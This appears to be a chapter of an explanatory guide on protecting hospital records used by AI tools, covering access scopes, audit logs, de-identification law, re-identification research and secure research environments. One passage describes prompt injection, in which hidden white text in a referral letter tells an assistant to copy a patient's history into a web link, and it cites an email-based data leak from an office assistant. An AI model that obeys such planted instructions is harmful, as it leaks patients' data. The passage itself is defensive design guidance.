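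This review works only if overrides are rare. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied Norwegian hospital logs in 2006 and found that staff had used exceptional access for 54% of patients' records. At that rate, staff click through the warning as a matter of routine, and nobody can investigate every use. Larkfield should count overrides by ward. If staff on one ward make forty a week, the ordinary access rule probably doesn't fit how they work, and changing it will do more good than reprimanding them.

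### Programs with more access than doctors

Once the patient is stable, her doctor asks for a summary of her notes. A program fetches them and sends them to the language model. Because any doctor may ask about any patient at any hour, the simplest design lets the program's service account read every inpatient's notes, which is wider access than any clinician at Larkfield has.

Anyone who steals the account's credentials can therefore read all of the hospital's notes. Larkfield can reduce this risk by allowing the account to connect from only one server, replacing its credentials automatically, and forbidding people to sign in with it.

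A broad service account can also leak data without any theft. Suppose Larkfield restricts psychiatric notes to the psychiatric team. A physiotherapist asks an AI assistant whether there is anything he should know before he helps a patient to walk. The assistant searches the records using its broad service account, finds a psychiatric note, and mentions a suicide attempt in its answer. The record system allowed this because it checked the service account's permissions, which covered the note, instead of the physiotherapist's.

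Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. Norm Hardy named it in 1988, after an incident involving a compiler (a program that translates code). The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, and when a user gave it the name of the billing file there, it overwrote that file. The user did not have permission to do this directly. The problem is harder to spot with a language model, because its answer may paraphrase a note that the user is not allowed to see and not show where the information came from.

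Access rights have to be checked before a note reaches the model, so that the model never receives notes the user may not see. Instructing the model to keep psychiatric information from physiotherapists is unreliable, because the model may misjudge what counts as psychiatric and users can often extract what is already in the prompt. Dhiman recommends placing a layer between the record system and the model that limits each request to the minimum necessary records.

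### Permissions for one patient at a time

Hospitals can get much of the way with SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a widely used standard for exchanging health records, which divides them into types such as *Observation* (for test results and vital signs) and *DocumentReference* (for notes). SMART is a method by which apps ask for limited access to those records. The permissions are called *scopes*, and each begins with one of three words:

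- `patient/` covers one patient's record. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` lets an app read and search that patient's observations, but not change them.
- `user/` covers whatever the signed-in user may open, across all her patients.
- `system/` is for programs that run with no user present, such as the sepsis loader.

When the doctor opens the summary tool from inside a chart, the tool requests scopes covering that patient's notes and results. The record system checks who the doctor is and issues a *token*, a temporary pass for that patient and those types of data. The tool sends the token with every request, and the record system rejects requests for any other patient's notes. The newer version of the standard allows narrower scopes, such as one that covers laboratory results but no other observations.

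A safe design gives the tool only the overlap of three sets:

A = U ∩ T ∩ P

Here U is everything the user may open, T is everything the hospital has approved the tool to read, and P is the current patient's record. For the physiotherapist, U leaves out psychiatric notes, so A does too, even if T includes them. SMART supplies P and most of T but leaves U to the record system. If that system checked only the token's scopes, it would still give the physiotherapist's assistant the psychiatric notes. Larkfield should test this with an invented patient by asking the assistant questions from accounts that should not get an answer.

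Scopes are also coarse for free text. A scope for notes covers both a surgeon's two-line update and a long account of childhood abuse, unless the hospital has labelled the sensitive notes and the system enforces those labels.

Search indexes can bypass scopes. If a program with `system/` access copies notes into an index overnight, the assistant can search the copy the next day without sending a request to the record system. Each passage in the index therefore needs the access rules of the note it came from, and the index must apply the current version of those rules. If a patient has the hospital restrict her record on Tuesday, permissions copied on Monday are out of date.

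Summaries also need access rules, because if the tool saves a summary in the chart, ward clerks may be able to read it even though they could not open the notes it summarizes. The simplest rule is to give the summary the strictest restriction on any of its sources. This will sometimes hide a harmless summary, but a clinician can then write an ordinary note.

A token cannot control what a program does with data it has legitimately received. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an attacker could add a line in white type to a referral letter, instructing the assistant to copy the patient's history into a web link. In 2025 Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak data its user had access to. Microsoft then fixed the flaw. A per-patient token would not prevent such an attack in a hospital,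 but it would limit the leak to one patient's data.

AI agents add risk because they may be able to change records as well as read them. Stanford's MedAgentBench, published in 2025, tests whether agents can complete 300 tasks in a simulated record system with 100 patients. A hospital also has to test what an agent does when a task requires data that its user is not allowed to see. Lewis (2026), in *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, stresses strict authorisation for AI in hospitals. For Larkfield, this would mean giving each agent an identity separate from those of its user and other programs, and applying separation of duties to it. For instance, an agent could draft an order for antibiotics but would not have permission to sign it.

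The sepsis loader cannot use per-patient tokens from doctors, because it runs every fifteen minutes whether or not a doctor is there. It needs `system/` access to all current inpatients, so Larkfield has to limit that access through the list of approved fields and the network rules.

### What the log must contain

A poor access log can leave a patient unable to find out who has read her record. This happened to an HIV-positive Finnish nurse who received treatment at the public hospital where she worked. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. At the time, staff throughout the hospital could open the patient register. When she asked who had read her record, the hospital could not tell her, because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed them by department, not by person, and deleted them when the file went back to the archive.

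The nurse sued and lost because she could not prove that anyone had read her record unlawfully, and the Finnish courts ordered her to pay the other side's costs. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. The Court considered it wrong to place the burden of proof on her when the hospital's own record-keeping had left her without evidence. She received €5,771.80 for the costs she had been ordered to pay, €8,000 for distress and €20,000 for legal expenses.

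The European Court of Human Rights called for protection "to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access". Finland had argued that a hospital cannot verify every request in advance, because doctors often need records urgently. That argument was reasonable, and no hospital with an emergency override could meet the court's standard literally. But the court also said that the nurse would have been in a better position if the hospital had either restricted access to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened her file. A hospital that grants access quickly therefore needs to keep a thorough log of who opens each record.

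An AI tool can recreate the Finnish problem. If the summary program reads notes under its own service account, the log may show only that "summary-service" opened a chart at 2.43, which, like the name of a department, doesn't tell the patient who saw the notes.

The Dutch logging standard NEN 7513, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied to Haga, already has a remedy. It requires a log to show what happened, when, to which patient's record and by which user, and also the responsible person on whose behalf the user acted. For an AI query, the program is the user and the doctor is the responsible person. A full entry for the summary might look like this:

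| Field | Example | How a reviewer would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | The intensive-care doctor | To know whom to ask |
| Program | Summary tool's service account | To separate the tool's reading from hers |
| Patient | Record number | To answer a patient's complaint |
| Time and place | 2.43 a.m., workstation on the ward | To compare with the staff rota |
| Reason | Emergency override, cardiac arrest | To check against the list of emergency calls |
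| Scopes granted | Notes and results, this patient, one hour | To see whether the tool had too much access |
| Data retrieved | Reference numbers of 14 notes and 31 results | To see what the tool read, even if the answer left it out |
| Model | Name and version | To investigate a faulty answer |
| Prompt and answer | Pointer to a restricted copy | To see what the doctor asked and learned |
| Result | Shown on screen, not saved | To trace where the information went |

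Dhiman notes that logging designs often omit prompts and retrieved context, although a hospital needs them to reconstruct who saw what. But Dhiman's design for a clinical assistant also disables or redacts the logging of prompts and answers that contain PHI, because such a log is another copy of patient data. Larkfield can meet both needs by putting reference numbers in the main log and keeping the text in a separate store that fewer people can read and that is deleted sooner.

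The log should also record refused requests. If a clerk repeatedly tries and fails to open her former husband's chart, no data have leaked, but the hospital would want to know.

Nobody should be able to edit entries in the audit trail. Stibbe's *Belgian data protection authority fines hospital after data breach* lists tamper-proof logging among the measures hospitals may need. A common method is to copy each entry immediately to a second system that accepts new entries but no changes.

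HIPAA requires hospitals to keep security documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes every access log. The GDPR sets no fixed period but requires a reason for keeping personal data. The Finnish nurse first suspected a leak in 1992 and asked for an official inquiry in 1996, and that four-year gap is a fair reason to keep the identity fields for several years.

The record system's logs also don't show what happens to data after someone exports them. If a model developer copies the training table to her laptop, the log records the export but not each time she opens the copy. *Towards Compliant Data Management Systems for Healthcare ML*, by Ramakrishnan, Nori and colleagues, describes a prototype built to track sensitive data across machines and users throughout a project, and presents it as a first effort that demonstrates how difficult such tracking is. It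 would be easier for Larkfield to keep the training data on a server that prevents developers from downloading them.

### Who reads the log

The Haga hospital's record system logged every action, and the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) accepted the hospital's policy on who should have access. But 197 employees opened the file of a well-known Dutch person in 2018. The hospital first concluded that 100 of them had no right to do so, and later revised that number to 85.

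Between January and October 2018, Haga checked the well-known patient's log on its own initiative and six other patients' logs because patients or staff asked. It then planned to check six files a year, or one for every 4,750 of its about 28,500 annual admissions. The regulator called this clearly inadequate. It also objected to relying on random samples at all, because they don't target the places where misuse is likely. The regulator accepted Haga's plan for a weekly review of all emergency overrides, but only as a check on overrides. Most snooping needs no override, since the employee's ordinary role already gives access to the file.

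Haga replied that the checks took too long because someone had to go through the log line by line and decide whether each person belonged to the patient's treatment team. The early steps took about eight hours per file, a third to a half of the whole job. The regulator answered that a lack of resources does not excuse a hospital's breach.

Haga was right about the arithmetic, though. At 16 to 24 hours per file, a full-time reviewer working 1,700 hours a year could check about 70 to 105 files, still well under 1% of admissions. Hospitals of this size need software to choose which entries a person should read.

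The regulator also threatened Haga with a penalty of €100,000 for every two weeks of delay after the start of October 2019, up to €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker. In 2021 the district court in The Hague cut the fine to €350,000. Holst, Advokater's *GDPR decisions* (2021) says the court accepted the basic fine of €310,000 but reduced the additions because the hospital had taken steps against unauthorised access and had since improved its sign-in and log checks. The Dutch regulator later fined a second hospital, OLVG, for inadequate protection of medical records. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* reports that OLVG introduced structured log reviews and two-factor sign-in during the investigation.

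Research suggests that software can find much of the snooping in patient records. In 2011 Aziz Boxwala and colleagues trained statistical models on 1,291 accesses that privacy officers had labelled suspicious or appropriate. They tested the models on 58 accesses that a hospital had separately investigated and found improper. The better model caught 79% of them, and a simpler baseline method caught none. Because the hospital already knew about these 58 cases, the test could not show how well the models find snooping that nobody has suspected.

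False alarms are a serious obstacle. Suppose staff open charts a million times a month, 100 of those accesses are improper, and monitoring software catches 79 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. The software would then raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed the last 120 alarms may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

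Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, at the University of Michigan, developed a method that searches the hospital's data for a legitimate reason for each access to a patient's record, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened it or an order for a test. It explained more than nine in ten accesses, which leaves reviewers with far fewer to check. But a nurse who snoops on a patient on the same ward would still appear to have a legitimate reason.

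Warning staff promptly after unauthorised access may matter more than detecting every case. In a trial published in 2022, John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai followed 444 employees of a large medical centre whom software had flagged for unauthorised access. Of the 219 who were sent a warning by email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of the 225 who were not warned. Culbertson ran a company that sells such software, and the trial covered only one medical centre, but the difference is very large for a measure as simple as an email.

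Methods for detecting unusual human behaviour don't suit service accounts. With 400 inpatients, the sepsis loader reads 38,400 rows a day, which is normal for the loader but would be alarming for a nurse. Because the loader does the same thing every time, Larkfield can set an alarm for any read outside the loader's schedule, its list of fields or the current inpatients, and expect almost no false alarms. An assistant that answers free-form questions has no such fixed pattern, so its reads should go into the same review as those of the person it acts for. A nurse who asks it about a neighbour would then get the same scrutiny as one who opens the neighbour's chart.

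Patients can also help spot improper access in the log, because they know which staff members are their neighbours or former partners. Haga's patients could ask to see who had opened their files. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, that people may learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They have no general right to the employees' names, unless they need them to exercise their other rights effectively. HIPAA gives patients less access. They can request a list of certain disclosures outside the hospital, but they have no right to a list of the employees who opened their charts, though the Ohio hospital could choose to provide one.

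## De-identified data and secure research environments

Access rights and logs help Larkfield supervise its own staff and programs. University researchers and software firms also want to use hospital records to develop models, and Larkfield can give them access in two ways. It can alter the data until they no longer identify anyone and then hand over a copy, or it can keep the data detailed and control the environment in which outsiders use them.

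De-identification removes information that a model may need, and the hospital can't take back a copy it has shared. A secure research environment keeps the detail, but it costs money to run and slows research.

### HIPAA's Safe Harbor

Data that pass either of HIPAA's two tests for de-identification are no longer PHI. The Privacy Rule no longer restricts them, so a hospital may publish or sell them. Both tests are in section 164.514, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR.

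The *Safe Harbor* test is mainly a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, both for the patient and for her relatives, employers and household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- every part of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
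- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device numbers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no *actual knowledge* that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS's examples of identifying data include a patient's occupation listed as former president of the state university and a multiple birth so unusual that newspapers reported it. Reading studies about re-identification does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge, because HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be a simple method.

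Here is how part of the Ohio pneumonia patient's record might change:

| Field | In the record system | In a Safe Harbor file |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 2 November 1958 | 1958 |
| Home | Street, town and five-digit zip code | First three digits of the zip code |
| Admission | 14 March 2026, 9.20 a.m. | 2026 |
| First fever | 14 March 2026, 3.20 p.m. | 6 hours after admission |
| Lactate | 3.1 | 3.1 |
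| Record number | Hospital's own number | Random code |

Larkfield may keep a key that links the random codes to patients, as long as it doesn't disclose the key or use the codes for anything else. It may not derive the codes from patient information. If an engineer scrambled seven-digit record numbers with a publicly known formula, anyone could run the formula on all ten million possible numbers in seconds on a laptop and look up which number produced each code.

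### Why dates matter

Sepsis researchers dislike Safe Harbor's rule on dates the most, because sepsis develops over hours. But simple arithmetic shows that dates reveal a great deal.

In a county of 40,000 people, half of them women, with birth years spread evenly over 80 years, about 40,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 80 = 250 women share each birth year. If a tenth of them go into hospital each year, there are 25 admissions a year, or an average of 25 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.07 a day.

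Suppose a man knows that his neighbour was born in 1958 and went into hospital on 14 March. If the file gives only the year of admission, her record is one of about 25 that match. If it gives the exact date, he should expect only 0.07 other women to match, so there is roughly a 93% chance that only her record matches, in which case he can read everything else in it.

Safe Harbor also hides the county. If the three-digit zip area has 400,000 people, about 250 women born in 1958 go into hospital there each year, or 0.7 a day. If the exact date were restored, there would still be about an even chance that the neighbour's record was the only match. Date stamps in records that the University of Chicago shared with Google were central to the lawsuit *Dinerstein v Google*.

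Counting hours from admission, as in the table, keeps most of what a sepsis model needs. These intervals may well be unique to one patient, but HHS treats them as lower-risk because few people have another source to match them against. The researcher loses the season and the day of the week, which matters if she wants to study winter flu or weekend staffing.

### Expert Determination

A hospital that needs real dates can use HIPAA's other test, *Expert Determination*. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

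The expert usually starts by asking how an attacker would attach a name to a record. This requires a record that stands out from the others, another source that contains names, and enough shared information to match the two. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit zip code is unique for over half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and three-digit zip code. The risk also depends on how much the other source costs. When HHS wrote its guidance, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same hospital file carried more risk in North Carolina.

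If the risk is too high, the expert can delete values, replace them with broader ones or change them slightly. A common target is *k-anonymity*, where every record shares its identifying features with at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 10, the man looking for his neighbour would find at least ten matching records and couldn't tell which was hers. This fails if those patients have something sensitive in common. If they all had HIV, he would learn that she has it without knowing which record is hers.

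An expert may also consider where the recipient will use the data and what she has agreed not to do. The expert could therefore approve exact admission dates for a researcher working on a locked-down server but refuse them for one who wants the file on her laptop. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval, because new data sources and better computers make matching easier.

The expert assesses an *anticipated* recipient, but that recipient can pass the file to someone the expert never considered, because de-identified data are no longer PHI and HIPAA doesn't require a data use agreement for them. A hospital should prevent this by contract, and Larkfield would need to add its own terms to do so.

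### *EDPS v SRB*

The GDPR has no checklist like Safe Harbor. Pseudonymised data are still personal data for whoever holds the key. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, because no one can identify the people in them by means *reasonably likely* to be used. For years lawyers disagreed about whether pseudonymised data are still personal data for a recipient who has no key.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in September 2025. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the dispute followed the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects on those investors. Several people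 complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

The EDPS agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision. The Court of Justice then set aside that court's judgment and held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the pseudonyms prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient.

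The SRB nevertheless lost on the point that had started the case. When a controller collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, and the SRB knew who these people were when it collected theirs. Whether Deloitte could later identify them was irrelevant to that duty. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, notes that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data in essentially the same way and that the findings apply equally to the GDPR. An Irish hospital that plans to share coded records with a university must therefore say so in its privacy notice, even if the university could never identify a patient.

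### The European regulators' draft test

National regulators then tried to develop a method from the judgment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July, would replace guidance from 2014 (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The public consultation ends on 30 October (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026), so the wording may still change.

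Under the draft, the assessor first establishes for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous. For each such organisation, the assessor then asks whether the data relate to a person and whether the organisation could identify that person. An organisation can identify someone even without her name if it can distinguish her from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently. For the data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero.

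The assessor then applies three criteria:

- *No Record Isolation*: the data contain no unique combination of values that belongs to one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can connect a record to another record about the same person in a different dataset.
- *No Inference*: nobody can draw a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect her rights or interests and that depends on her own data, not just on general knowledge.

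Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to look further, in particular at whether someone could use the isolated or linked records to single out a person.

The limit on inference matters for machine learning. Suppose a file of old admissions shows that patients with high lactate often die, and a doctor uses this to judge a new patient's risk. The conclusion is personal data about the new patient, but it doesn't make the old file personal data, because the doctor has learned from the file about patients in general. The file would be personal data if someone could use it to discover that a particular former patient had died.

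An organisation can apply the criteria in a simplified way, ignoring differences between the people who might try to identify a patient. This approach is cautious, so the organisation will sometimes treat anonymous data as personal. Alternatively, the organisation can make a *contextual* assessment of what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do.

The EDPB illustrates the contextual method with a research institute that holds patients' sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode alongside medical data. The institute assumes that a hacker or the wrong recipient of an email might get the table. It concludes that none of them would know that a particular patient was in it, because no list of participants exists and the staff never met the patients. Larkfield could not conclude this about its own nurses, who know which patients were on the ward in March.

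Two further rules limit what an organisation can achieve by sending data elsewhere. If a hospital can identify the patients in its data, the data are also personal for a company that processes them on the hospital's behalf, even if the company can't identify anyone itself. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical measures but can't replace them, because people revise contracts and sometimes ignore them.

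### One file under both laws

Suppose the Irish hospital removes the Safe Harbor identifiers from its sepsis admission records, leaving no location more precise than "Ireland", and sends the file to the data-science team in Ohio for retraining. The hospital keeps the key that links the records to patients.

| Who holds the file | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio company, working for the Irish hospital | De-identified, so no longer PHI | Personal data, because the hospital can identify the patients |
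| Irish hospital, with the key | Does not apply | Personal data |
| Irish hospital, after destroying the key | Does not apply | Probably still personal data |
| Independent university without the key | Does not apply | Possibly anonymous |

In the third row, destroying the key doesn't help much because the hospital still has the original charts. The pattern of a patient's hourly lactate, heart rate and temperature is almost certainly unique, so a short program could match each row of the dataset to its chart.

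Whether the file is anonymous for the university depends on what other information the university can obtain. If one of its researchers also works at the hospital and can open charts there, the file is hard to describe as anonymous.

In Ohio, then, the company could stop applying HIPAA's safeguards to the file, but as a processor it would still have to secure the file under Article 32 of the GDPR and delete or return it when the work ended. The EDPB also tells controllers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable, so the Irish hospital can't use the American term "de-identified" in its privacy notice.

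### Too loose or too burdensome

Some privacy advocates think a test that varies with the holder is too loose. When the Commission proposed its own version in the Digital Omnibus, the Austrian group noyb objected that people's rights would depend on what each company could do with the data and planned to do with them, neither of which a patient can check. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, on the policy blog digidata, replies that much of the civil-society response to the judgment and the Omnibus was "politically understandable, but legally poor", and that it could discourage organisations from anonymising data at all. These critics were writing before the EDPB published its draft.

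Companies have tried to exploit the relative test. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, describes a British retailer, DSG, whose attackers obtained details of more than 5.6 million payment cards, mostly without names. DSG argued that card numbers without names were not personal data in the attackers' hands, so it had no duty to protect them. The Court of Appeal rejected this in February 2026, holding that DSG's own ability to identify its customers was enough to give it a duty of security.

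A French case the same month is closer to clinical machine learning. GERS, a health-data company, held two databases in which codes replaced names. One covered 13.4 million medical consultations under 4 million patient codes, and the other had about 78 million customer codes from 8,500 pharmacies. The databases included age, sex, illnesses, drugs, the date and sometimes the exact time of a visit, and information that could identify the doctor. The French regulator found that an ordinary spreadsheet program was enough to reconstruct one person's path through the health system. France's highest administrative court agreed that these were personal data and considered it irrelevant that nobody had put a name to a record.

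So far, courts have not let the relative test become an easy way to avoid data protection law. The complaint that the test is too burdensome is harder to answer. According to the board's own report, EDPB (2026), participants at a workshop in December 2025, before the draft appeared, warned that contextual assessment would be very burdensome in practice, especially for smaller organisations.

*Anonymisation After SRB*, from the same blog, digidata, welcomes the contextual approach but calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". The draft lists who might try to identify someone, from neighbours and rogue employees to foreign intelligence agencies, without saying clearly when each one matters. It recommends rechecking old data periodically but doesn't say how often, or who should do it once the data have been passed on. The blog post also says the draft gives too little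 credit to audited environments, accredited researchers and other controls on how people work.

These criticisms are fair. A Larkfield analyst could de-identify a table under Safe Harbor in an afternoon, while the Irish assessment might occupy a statistician, a lawyer and a security specialist for weeks. But Safe Harbor is quick partly because it ignores most of what an attacker might know. The Irish hospital would do better to treat detailed records as personal data and spend those weeks on a secure environment.

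### How often re-identification succeeds

Measured success rates of re-identification attacks range from almost zero to over 80%, largely because the attackers worked on different kinds of data and started with different information.

In 2011 Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky reported an attempt to identify patients in about 15,000 hospital records that met HIPAA's de-identification standard, by matching them with commercial data about named people. They correctly identified two patients. Two years later Latanya Sweeney bought Washington State's hospital discharge data for $50 and compared them with 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital. She matched 35 of the stories, or 43%, to a single record. That file kept five-digit zip codes, so it would have failed Safe Harbor. An attacker can also learn from a newspaper story what happened and roughly when, which a marketing database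 doesn't include.

Removing the listed identifiers does not always prevent re-identification. Sweeney and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had correctly named about a quarter of the participants they tested in a small California environmental study, using data redacted to Safe Harbor's standard. The participants came from small communities, and the researchers knew which ones. Medical images can also reveal identity. In 2019, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reconstructed faces from the head scans of 84 volunteers, and face-recognition software matched 70 of them to the correct photograph.

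All these studies came before capable language models, which can do much of the searching that used to take a person hours. In early 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested models on pseudonymous accounts from online forums. In one test, their best method linked about two-thirds of the accounts to the correct person at a setting where nine in ten of its matches were right, while the best older method linked almost none.

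Forum users leave far more traces on the web than hospital patients do, so that rate is a poor guide to the risk for a table of blood results. It is more worrying for clinical notes, which mention jobs, families and accidents. Lavender Jiang and colleagues at New York University showed in 2026 that a model could infer characteristics such as a patient's sex and neighbourhood from notes after the Safe Harbor identifiers had been removed. Each inference narrows the list of people the patient could be. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks easier still, which is a good reason to treat any risk estimate from before 2025 with caution.

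### Identifiers left in notes

Free text is hard to de-identify because software misses some of the identifiers. HHS makes no exception for notes, so Safe Harbor requires removing a recognisable name from the text of a nurse's note as well as from a name field.

Language models have produced very different results on this task. Bayan Altalla and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4, by now an old model, found only 83% of the identifying text in clinical notes, although nearly everything it removed was identifying. The same year, Isabella Wiest and colleagues ran an open model, Llama 3, on a local computer, and it removed over 99% of the characters that carried identifying information in 250 German clinical letters. The two teams used different notes, instructions and ways of counting, so the results can't be compared directly, but they show that a hospital has to test a tool on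 its own notes.

Rachel Kuo, Andrew Soltan and colleagues in Oxford compared automated de-identification with human performance, using 3,650 records in which people had marked the identifiers by hand. Microsoft's specialised service came closest to human performance, and GPT-4 also did well. Some of the smaller general-purpose models changed the notes or added text to them, which could be worse than missing a name if another medical model is then trained on those notes.

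Even very good de-identification software misses many identifiers in a large archive. Suppose Larkfield has 20,000 notes with ten identifiers each. Software that finds 99.5% of the identifiers would miss 1,000. Most of those would be harmless on their own, such as a first name or a ward's telephone number, but a few might be a full name next to a psychiatric diagnosis.

Replacing the identifiers the software finds with realistic false ones helps protect any real names it missed, because a reader who sees "Mrs Kelly" can't easily tell whether the name is real or invented. Staff should also look for deletions that damage the text, since software can mistake Parkinson or Hodgkin for a patient's name. No tool of this kind reliably catches a sentence like "her son, the fire chief, found her on the kitchen floor", which contains no name but identifies the family to people in their town.

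### A project inside a secure research environment

A *secure research environment* lets researchers analyse data where it is held, instead of sending them a copy. Many such environments use the *Five Safes*, a set of questions that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. The questions cover the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether Larkfield's sepsis model misses more cases at weekends. She asks the Irish hospital for ten years of admission records with exact dates.

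The researcher's application describes her question, the fields she needs and the tables she expects to publish. The hospital's committee asks whether the project has a lawful purpose and is likely to benefit patients, which is the test of a *safe project*. For Irish records, the test includes the national rules on consent for health research. *Safe people* means that she has been trained in confidentiality and that her university will take responsibility if she breaks the rules.

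The committee then considers *safe data*. Her question depends on the day of the week, not the date, so the committee gives her weekdays, hours since admission and random patient codes. It gives her only three years of admissions, because the model wasn't in use before then.

The researcher works in a *safe setting*. She signs in with two-factor authentication and sees a remote desktop that has no internet connection, no email and no way to copy text to her own computer. The software can't stop her from photographing the screen with her phone, so her training and her university's liability matter, and the environment shows her only the records she needs.

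When a researcher asks to take a table out of the secure environment, a trained checker checks whether it is a *safe output*, meaning that it reveals nothing about an individual. Small numbers are the obvious risk, because "one death among women under 30" may describe someone the reader knew. Subtraction is easier to miss. If one table shows 41 deaths in the whole hospital and another shows 40 outside the maternity ward, readers can work out that one patient died in maternity. The checker therefore needs to see what the researcher has already taken out and what other people have published from the same records.

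Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts criticised the Five Safes framework in 2020, arguing that it gives no reason to prefer strong technical protection to weak, and that it treats the risk of disclosure as fixed when it grows over time. A committee can answer all five questions badly and still feel that it has followed a procedure, so the framework is more useful for organising the committee's discussion than for proving that the data are safe.

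Keeping data in a secure research environment doesn't by itself exempt it from HIPAA or the GDPR. Under HIPAA, Larkfield would still need a permission, such as the one for limited data sets, or an expert's finding that the risk of re-identification was very small in that setting. Under the GDPR, access restrictions count in favour of anonymity, but the EDPB says they are not enough on their own. In any case, the records the researcher sees are still personal data for the hospital.

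### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing general practitioner (GP) records in England, is stricter because researchers who use it never see a patient's record. Ben Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford and its partners built it in 2020 to study Covid-19.

A researcher first applies to NHS England for approval. She writes a program that specifies which patients and variables she wants, and tests it on her own computer with randomly generated dummy patients. She sends the program to the system, which runs it on the real records without moving them from the data centres of the companies that supply GPs' software. A public log shows which programs have run, and other people can read the code.

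A researcher's results first go to a restricted area, where she can view summary tables and graphs. She must remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest, usually to the nearest five. Two trained checkers review each file before anyone can release it.

The method can be used for serious research. The first study to use it, published in *Nature* in 2020, analysed the records of more than 17 million adults and identified factors associated with 10,926 deaths from Covid-19.

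This approach suits simple counts better than model development. Dummy records lack the odd errors of real ones, so a program that runs on them may fail on the real records, and the researcher has to find out why without looking at those records. That is manageable when she is counting deaths by age group, but much harder when she is developing a model and needs to see why it predicted sepsis for a particular patient. For Larkfield, a sensible compromise would be to let most outsiders work this way and give a few approved developers a remote desktop with pseudonymised records.

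### The European Health Data Space

EU law will soon require secure environments for much of this research. Regulation 2025/327 created the European Health Data Space, which covers patients' access to their own records and the *secondary use* of health data for purposes such as research and policy. It has been in force since March 2025, but most of its duties start later:

| Date | What applies |
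|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation's general rules; also the Commission's deadline for detailed requirements on secure environments |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of most kinds of health data |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of the remaining kinds, including genomic and clinical-trial data |

From 2029, a researcher or company will be able to apply to a national *health data access body* for a permit. Permitted purposes include training and testing AI systems for health care, but the regulation forbids uses such as setting someone's insurance premium or advertising to patients. The body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. Hospitals, including Larkfield's in Ireland, will have to supply the data covered by a permit, and patients will have a right to opt out.

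The body must provide anonymised data if they are enough for the purpose. Otherwise, it may give access to pseudonymised data but must keep the key from the user. Article 73 allows access only through a secure processing environment, where each person named in the permit has an individual login and can reach only the data the permit covers. The operator must keep access logs for at least a year. Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics.

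This last rule is straightforward to apply to a table, but researchers will also want to export the models they train, and it is much less clear how anyone could show that a model contains no personal data.

### Taking a trained model out

A checker can review a table of 20 cells by looking at each number, because each has a meaning, such as the number of deaths in an age group. A neural network may have ten million weights, none of which means anything individually, so she can't check it this way or apply a rule like the one about counts of seven or fewer.

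Some kinds of model are harder to approve for export than others. A simple formula with twelve coefficients, fitted to 40,000 admissions, is nearly as easy to approve as a table. A *decision tree*, which sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, is a little harder. If one of its final groups contains a single patient, the tree may reveal what happened to her, so the checker can require at least ten patients in every group. Some models store training records. A *nearest-neighbour* model, for example, predicts by finding the most similar past patients, so exporting it means exporting those patients' data.

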